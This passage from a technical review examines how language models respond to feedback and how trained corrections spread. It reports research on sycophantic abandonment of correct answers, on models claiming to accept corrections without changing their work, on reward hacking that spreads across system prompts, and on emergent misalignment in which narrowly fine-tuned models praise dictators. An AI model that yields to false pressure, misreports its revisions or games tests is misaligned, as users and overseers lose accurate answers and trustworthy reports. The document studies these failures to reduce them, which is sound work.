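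Newer models still show the effect, though they are hard to compare directly with these older ones. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, both models left some faults unfixed after feedback, the small one far more than the large one. Some of these failures may be due to the feedback, which was less complete than GPT-4.1 mini's. Sadhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that resistance persists. They found that GPT-5.1 rarely withdrew a conclusion after a new fact meant it no longer held.

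Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong answers and kept every right answer, so their experiment could not penalise a model for accepting feedback too readily.

### When models give up correct work

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* does test for this. The researchers asked Resonance-8B, a small model trained to predict the product of a chemical reaction, 5,000 questions and sent a second message after each answer, whether or not it was right. The table gives the results for the fully trained model, whose first answers were right 41.6% of the time.

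| Second message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a neutral review | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Says there may be an issue | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Says the answer is incorrect | 32.3% | 6.4% |
| Says an evaluator marked it incorrect | 30.1% | 5.8% |
| Says the answer is correct | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| None, with a fresh attempt instead | 25.1% | 17.4% |

Training made the model more accurate but no better at judging criticism. Across three stages of training, when the model was simply told that its answer was incorrect, it changed 22–32% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. The last stage, which trained the model to prefer correct traces to incorrect ones, raised the share of right answers it abandoned from 21.5% to 32.3%.

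For the fully trained model, a fresh attempt corrected almost three times as many wrong answers as the accusation did, and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The accusation made the model change its answer without helping it find a better one. The message also told the model to work out where its reasoning had gone wrong, but the chat format had removed that reasoning and left only the answer. Feedback that names a step and gives a reason might work better, but the researchers did not test it. They also did not repeat the experiment on their larger model.

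Qu and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they averaged results over four small models. Their baseline was a split group, in which three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Unanimous wrong peers raised the share of right answers lost from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimous right peers raised the share of wrong answers corrected only from 32.7% to 51.5%. The baseline exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the right answer already had the most votes in the split group. The questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped the model correct its answers. Calling one peer in a split group something like "team leader" raised the loss of right answers to 20.6%.

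*TRUSSTUTOR-BENCH* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It tested thirteen models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, which are frameworks of connected bars. The models first solved the problems, then received a student's correct solution to each in numbered steps. The student insisted that the solution was wrong, said that friends, a professor and the answer key all disagreed with it, and asked where the mistake was. A model that agreed was supposed to name the first faulty step, so it had to blame a correct one.

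| Model | Problems solved | Correct student work confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

Some of these failures could occur because the model can't solve the problem, so the researchers counted only problems that a model had solved itself. Gemini 4 Argon still rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions to those problems, and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 50.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second at solving problems but seventh at defending correct work, so skill at solving problems doesn't reliably predict resistance to wrong feedback.

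When the student's work did contain an error and the student only asked whether it was correct, every model found at least 90% of the errors. Nearly all of these were in the first or second step, which made them easy to locate. The researchers did not ask the same neutral question about correct work, so some models may have rejected it even without pushback. They also ran each model only once per task and tested only one form of pushback. The results still suggest that models can avoid giving in to false flags, because the best ones almost never did.

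### Why training against giving in can backfire

A developer might train a model to keep its answer whenever a user objects. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested what this does to justified corrections. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. The researchers separated two rates:

yielding = right answers abandoned after an objection without evidence ÷ right first answers

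updating = wrong answers corrected after a note with real evidence ÷ wrong first answers

A good model has a low rate of yielding to wrong feedback and a high rate of updating after right feedback. Over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged a yielding rate of 70.5% and an updating rate of 60.7%, while Qwen3-8B averaged 17.1% and 53.7%.

The researchers then trained four small models to prefer keeping a right answer under pressure. On a fact-checking set, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 32.9 points but also cut its updating by 53.7 points, from around 80%. When the evidence came as the user's own claim, updating fell by 48.9 points. Training only on justified updates could cause the reverse problem. On a set of arithmetic problems, it raised updating by 15.0 points and yielding by 11.7.

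The trade-off is common but not inevitable. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training against pressure cut Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 41.9 points and raised its updating by about 10 points. Training on both kinds of example also removed the damage on the fact-checking set. But this joint training failed to improve both abilities together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

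Ma and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. On one set of questions, they ranked the neurons that contributed most to each behaviour, and the two top-50 lists shared 32–45 neurons. The average activation changes under pressure and under evidence also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of around 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). If the two behaviours use the same parts of the model, training that suppresses one can easily suppress the other. However, the researchers compared both conditions with a run that had no second message, so some of the shared neurons may just respond to the arrival of another message.

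### Rewarding the four transitions separately

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't train a model to distinguish good changes from bad ones. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the change between a model's first answer and its answer after feedback.

| First answer | Answer after feedback | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
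| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

During training, the model receives randomly chosen feedback: a challenge to its first answer, a request to check it or an expression of approval. The tone of the feedback is unrelated to whether the answer is right, so the model can't get a high reward by changing its answer after every criticism. A small penalty for staying wrong encourages some attempts at correction. When the researchers raised this penalty from 0.1 to 0.4, corrections fell sharply and the model abandoned more right answers.

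The next table shows how Qwen3.5-9B's results changed as they added each part of the method. The figures are percentages of all questions, averaged over three sets of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward for each transition | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
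| With the weights above | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| With more weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| With a separate model to settle the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

Rewarding final answers increased corrections and losses of right answers by about the same amount. The fifth row is the best evidence for ReCrit, because corrections nearly tripled while losses of right answers fell by more than a third. The last row has the highest accuracy, but it also has more of these losses than the untrained model. The extra model reads the candidate answers and reasons briefly before choosing, so it can correct a mistake or introduce a new one.

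Xu and colleagues judge whole answers to closed questions. For localised revision, a developer could apply the same four rewards to each step, mixing correct and incorrect flags. A model would then lose reward for making S5 wrong even if the same revision fixed S2.

### When acting on a flag pays

Let p be the probability that a flag is right. Let a be the probability that acting on a right flag repairs the fault, and b the probability that acting on a false flag damages a sound step. If a repair is worth as much as damage costs, acting pays when

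p × a > (1 − p) × b

Suppose a = 0.6 and b = 0.25. If 80% of a reviewer's flags are right, acting on 100 flags repairs 48 faults and damages 5 sound steps. If only 20% are right, it repairs 12 and damages 20, so the model would do better to ignore the reviewer. The rule has the same form as Hegde's condition for retrying flagged solutions, so the break-even point is

p > b ÷ (a + b) = 0.25 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.29

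A developer can measure a by sending right flags on faulty traces, and b by sending false flags on correct ones. Estimating p requires checking a sample of the reviewer's past flags. All three depend on the source and type of feedback. For example, p should be higher for a flag from a program that checks equations than for one from a process reward model on a hard problem, and a should be higher when the flag supplies the right replacement.

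When the chemistry model was flatly told that its answer was wrong, a was 0.064 and b was 0.323. By the rule, obeying would help only if more than 83% of such statements were true, but 58% were true in the experiment.

Spoiling a correct step may also do more harm than fixing a faulty one does good, for instance if people have already approved the correct steps. ReCrit's weights imply that it does, since correcting a wrong answer instead of leaving it wrong gains 1.1, while spoiling a right answer instead of keeping it loses 1.6. With a and b as in the first example, those weights raise the break-even point from 29% to 38%.

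Repeated feedback makes b more important. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) cites work by Liu and Meng that treats repeated revision as a process with two states, right and wrong. If a and b stay the same and every answer goes through another revision each round, accuracy settles where the gains equal the losses:

long-run accuracy = a ÷ (a + b)

For the chemistry model told in every round that it was wrong, that would be about 17%, well below its initial 41.6%. This is only a rough guide because the rates would probably change from round to round. Accuracy could not fall in Jiang and colleagues' experiment because an outside check stopped the process at the first right answer, which made b zero.

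### Checking a flagged step

A model can check each flag instead of obeying or ignoring them all. Suppose the check lets through 90% of right flags and 20% of false ones. These rates are invented, and a and b are as before. The table gives repairs minus damaged steps per 100 flags.

| Share of flags that are right | Obey every flag | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 − 5 = 43 | 43.2 − 1 = 42.2 |
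| 20% | 12 − 20 = −8 | 10.8 − 4 = 6.8 |

The check prevents slightly more repairs than damage when the reviewer is reliable. But when the reviewer is unreliable, revision makes results worse overall without the check and better with it.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) includes a prompt that would suit such a check. It tells a critic to assume neither that an answer is right nor that it is wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy. The critic must not write a new answer, which keeps the judgement separate from the repair. Applied to one flagged step, the check could work like this:

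1. Turn the flag into a claim that can be tested, such as "shipping costs 150".
2. For a disputed assumption, look for the fact in the problem or a trusted record. For a disputed inference, test the rule, for example by trying x = 0 in x² = 5x.
3. Work out the step again from its inputs, without the old result or the reviewer's replacement in the prompt.
4. Change the step only if the evidence supports the objection, then update the steps that depend on it.

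The third action is best done in a new session that leaves out the reviewer's insistence, because many models in the truss experiment rejected solutions under pressure that they could reach without it. But if the model always makes the same mistake, a fresh calculation that agrees with the old step is weak evidence that the step is right, so the check must also test the reviewer's reason directly.

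General advice to think harder is a poor substitute for targeted feedback. In Qu and colleagues' tests, asking models to reflect made them less likely to change their answers, right or wrong. A model's own guess about where an error is can also make it worse at correcting the error. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that these guesses lowered GPT-3.5's correction rate from 26.8% to 15.5%, although that model is several generations old.

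In code, running the program can often settle whether feedback is right, though models that were falsely told a correct program had a bug still made needless edits. In prose, the deciding fact may be outside the trace, as the breakage rate would be if the problem didn't state it. The model then has to rely on the reviewer's track record or ask for the source. Feedback that includes its source should help, since Qwen3-8B's updating rate fell from 53.7% to 40.0% when Ma and colleagues presented the same evidence as a user's opinion instead of a reference note.

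### Reporting disagreement

If the check does not support a flag, the model should leave the step unchanged and explain why in terms the reviewer can verify. For the false flag on S5, it could write: "S5 stays at 120 because the problem gives 12 boxes at 10 each. If the price has changed to 12.50 a box, S5 becomes 150 and the profit falls by 30." This reply gives the evidence for 120, the new fact that would justify a change, and the effect of that change on the profit. The model should reconsider if the reviewer replies with a new price list, but it has little reason to if the reviewer only repeats the claim.

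When the model can't tell who is right, it should say so and give both results. If it doesn't have the trader's records, it could report a profit of 300 at the reviewer's breakage rate and 240 at the original rate, and ask for the records. This is better than silently choosing one, because the reviewer may be the only person who can settle the question.

A program should also compare the model's report with the steps it actually changed. The models in Jiang and colleagues' study nearly always expressed willingness to accept a correction, so this acknowledgement is no evidence that a model fixed its trace.

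## Keeping a trained correction from spreading to other cases

Training a model on a correction can cause errors on other problems, even if the correction changes only one step of a trace. If a developer trains the model on the correction to S2 in the jar trace, the model uses the changed weights for every other question too. It may then apply the one-eighth breakage rate to unrelated cases, such as another trader's plates.

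The equation x² = 5x shows how a correction can be right in one domain and wrong in another. In pure algebra, dividing by x is an error because it loses the solution x = 0. But if x is the side in metres of a square field whose area in square metres is five times its side, the equation is the same and x can't be zero, so dividing by x is valid and 5 is the only answer. A model that has learned to always include x = 0 would get the field problem wrong. It should have learned to check whether x can be zero before dividing, but the corrected trace is consistent with both rules.

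OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trained habit that spread in a deployed product. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward used to train it unintentionally favoured answers that mentioned goblins and other creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions increased during training with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction against goblins to that model's prompt in its coding tool.

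### C3PO

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied the same problem with written feedback. They call it overgeneralization when a model applies a comment where it doesn't belong. Their method, C3PO, starts from a single comment, such as a request to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone:

1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts to which the comment might apply.
2. In each category, GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, such as a request for a queue class in Python. It also writes near-scope prompts, which look related but should get the usual answer, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
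3. A program draws out-of-scope prompts from a public dataset, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
4. The model answers all the prompts as it normally would, then revises its in-scope answers to follow the comment.
5. Training teaches the model to prefer its revised in-scope answers to the originals, and to keep giving its original answers to the other prompts.

The loss has one term for each kind of prompt:

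L = L_prefer(in scope) + λ₁ L_imitate(out of scope) + λ₂ L_imitate(near scope)

L_prefer is the same type of loss used to train a model to prefer a correction over the old S3. L_imitate is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the model's own original answers. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training preserves those answers.

The researchers tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 100 comments. They wrote half themselves, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. In the table, "following" measures how much better the new answers obey the comment on prompts it applies to, with a maximum of 1. "Overapplying" measures how much answers to other prompts changed in the aspect the comment describes, from 0 to 1. The combined score is the average of following and one minus overapplying.

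| Method | Following | Overapplying | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, with other answers held in place | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Preference loss alone | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

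Putting the comment in the prompt produced the best compliance but more than three times as much overapplying as C3PO, so a model can overapply a comment even when its weights don't change. Training on the preference loss alone gave a combined score below 0.5, which is what a model would get by ignoring the comment and repeating its old answers.

Preserving the model's other answers too strictly can also weaken the correction. When Stephan and colleagues trained the model to match its original probabilities for every possible token, instead of only imitating its original answers, it followed the comments much less well.

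### Correcting a rule of inference

Many of those comments concerned style or format. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead tried to correct a faulty pattern of inference in *Reforming the Mechanism*. Suppose a scan shows bleeding or swelling whenever a patient has a brain aneurysm. A model that rules out an aneurysm because it sees no bleeding is reasoning invalidly, since the scan might show swelling. But if a disease always causes a fever, not having a fever does rule it out. Training has to remove the invalid pattern across all subject areas while leaving the valid one intact.

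The researchers measured generality, which is accuracy on other problems with the corrected pattern, and locality, which is accuracy on patterns the model already handled. With ordinary fine-tuning, a higher learning rate improved generality but reduced locality. Correcting one pattern interfered more with another when the two shared more internal connections. Their method, REdit, therefore trains the model to separate the patterns before correcting one.

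On the easiest logic problems, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the target patterns was 60.7% before any correction. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 63.8% with a locality of 84.9%, while REdit raised it to 74.1% with a locality of 94.3%. On the hardest problems, REdit reached only 55.0% accuracy, so it was better at preserving other patterns than at correcting the target ones.

### Holding the default behaviour in place

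Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, use C3PO's idea of preserving existing behaviour, but without generating near-scope prompts. They train a behaviour under one system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's question) while training the model to keep giving its original answers when there is no system prompt. The table shows how often two trained behaviours appeared under the training prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", and under other system prompts. Reward hacking here means writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones.

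| Model and behaviour | Ordinary training: same prompt | Ordinary training: other prompts | Default held: same prompt | Default held: other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mentions goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mentions goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.7% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 25.0% |

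The restraint covered only the default context, but it greatly reduced the spread to other prompts. Matching the original model's full probabilities worked about as well, unlike in C3PO. This may be because a system prompt marks the boundary clearly, while a model trained with C3PO has to infer from each question whether the comment applies.

The choice of training prompt also matters. Across 120 fine-tuned models, a behaviour tended to spread less if the training prompt shifted the model's internal activations further from their default state. A generic prompt is therefore a poor choice for a correction that should stay narrow. Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts. They leave open whether the results extend to contexts implied by a document or conversation, which is the kind of context most corrections to reasoning have.

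### How far narrow training can spread

Training a model on harmful answers in one subject can make it misbehave in others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model that began to praise dictators and recommend crimes after it was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports material gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on 168 prompts outside those subjects. Harmless data can also change unrelated behavior. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained on outdated bird names behaved in other ways as if it were in the 19th century.

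Although a sound correction is unlikely to make a model praise dictators, these results show that training on a narrow set of examples can change its behavior more broadly.

The spread can be fairly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering advice in one subject, then measured the same behaviour in others. Across models and training settings, the two rates roughly followed

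Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) = α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1), and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, a rate of 84% in the trained subject goes with 31% in the other. Weaker training that reaches only 50% goes with 16%.

Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, mostly reduced the spread by making the model learn less of the lesson. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule and similarly found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment.

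Unsafe advice spread less from medicine to home repairs when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the model's last three layers (β = 0.37) than when they trained only the first three (β = 0.63). Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. A developer who teaches a model to accept corrections in one subject should therefore check whether it has become too agreeable in others.

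### What else should change

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that the aim of model editing is itself underspecified. Model editing means changing a particular fact in a model's weights. Ideally, everything that follows from the new fact changes and everything else stays the same, as in AGM and later theories of belief revision. This requires a theory of what follows from the new fact, and the paper argues that for many facts no adequate theory exists.

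Suppose a developer edits a model to believe that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street. The edit leaves several equally plausible answers to where the prime minister lives now. Or suppose an edit adds the fact that a newly discovered animal has a backbone. This should affect the probability the model assigns to the animal being venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. The right response also depends on the model's other beliefs, so two models could respond differently to the same fact and both be rational. Finally, an edit usually comes without a source, which makes it hard to judge whether the model should accept it.

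Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which, for example, a person's education affects their likely occupation, and trained a small language model on text about it. Their standard for the right consequences of each edit came from a Bayesian model, which calculates how probabilities should change with new evidence. The language model learned the edited facts perfectly, but when an edit should also have changed a dependent fact, it got that fact right only 1% of the time. In one case, it learned that a woman had attended a different university but did not update her likely occupation. This inertia is in the model's weights rather than in a reasoning trace. The model had only 83 million parameters, and the researchers note that a larger one might do better.

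Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, state the objection mathematically. Training on one sentence does not determine how a model should continue text outside the training data, because infinitely many models can fit the edit equally well and still continue other text differently.

Newer models can partly make up for this by reasoning. The researchers inserted false facts into Qwen3.5-9B with ROME, an editing method from 2022, and asked questions that combined each false fact with another fact. The answers scored 65.8 out of 100 for agreement with the edit, up from 6.4 before it. In 81.3% of the correct answers, the model stated the edited fact and then worked out what followed. The edits also spread where they shouldn't. In a separate text-completion test, Ye and colleagues asked about a different property of the same subject,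 and the edited model preferred the inserted answer to the right one in 67% of cases.

### What a stated context settles

Much of the difficulty disappears if the correction applies only in a stated context. In the jar trace, the corrected breakage rate applies to one shipment, and its consequences follow by arithmetic. The model doesn't have to choose between possible worlds or change what it has learned about glass.

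A trained correction can also have a stated scope. Outside that scope, the model should behave as it did before the correction, and a developer can check this without a theory of belief. Someone still has to choose the scope, however. If fewer jars broke because of new packaging, the lower rate should also apply to other traders who use that packaging, so a scope limited to one trader would be too narrow. Within the scope, the model still has to revise any conclusions the correction affects.

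It is often easier to state where a correction applies in code than in prose. For example, 5 / 2 gives 2.5 in Python 3 and 2 in C, so a correction can specify the language it applies to, and tests can cover both languages.

A program should probably store a fact about one shipment as text, rather than in the model's weights, and add it to the prompt when that shipment comes up. The stored text needs careful management, since the comments in Stephan and colleagues' prompts often affected unrelated answers. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) finds that systems of this kind put much more effort into extracting rules from experience than into managing them afterwards. Training is better suited to general rules, such as checking for zero before dividing.

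### Testing the scope

A developer can test whether a trained rule has stayed within its scope as follows:

1. Write down the scope, including its exceptions. For the equation, the rule could be: "Do not divide by the unknown if it could be zero. Dividing is fine if the problem rules out zero."
2. Collect cases inside the scope, near it and outside it, and keep them out of the training data. Near cases should resemble the inside ones but need the old behaviour, like the square field.
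3. Record the right answer to each case before training.
4. Run the original model twice, to see how often its answers change by chance.
5. Train the model, run it with the same settings and compare the answers case by case.

The table gives invented results for 200 cases of each kind. The last two columns count cases that the original model got right on its first run but that came out wrong later.

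| Invented example | Right before training | Right after training | Right answers lost after training | Right answers lost when rerunning the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside: x could be zero | 88 | 172 | 6 | 7 |
| Near: the problem rules out zero | 184 | 150 | 40 | 6 |
| Outside: other subjects | 170 | 168 | 9 | 8 |

The model has learned the rule but applies it too widely. It got 40 near cases wrong that it had previously got right, compared with 6 by chance. Combining the three groups would hide this loss, because total accuracy rose from 74% to 82%. The developer should read the 40 answers to see what went wrong. If most of them involve a field with sides of length zero, the developer should add similar problems to the training data with the model's original correct answers, train again from the original model and test on new cases.

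The 200 outside cases show no clear damage, but they are too few to rule out rare failures. Even if a serious failure never appeared among them, its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The outside cases should also test more than accuracy. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, because two models with the same overall rate can behave badly in different ways.

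That benchmark also compares each fine-tuned model with one trained on matched harmless data. For the equation, the developer could train a second copy of the model on the same number of algebra problems without the new rule. If both copies lose right answers outside the scope, the fine-tuning itself is the likely cause, and rewriting the rule won't help.
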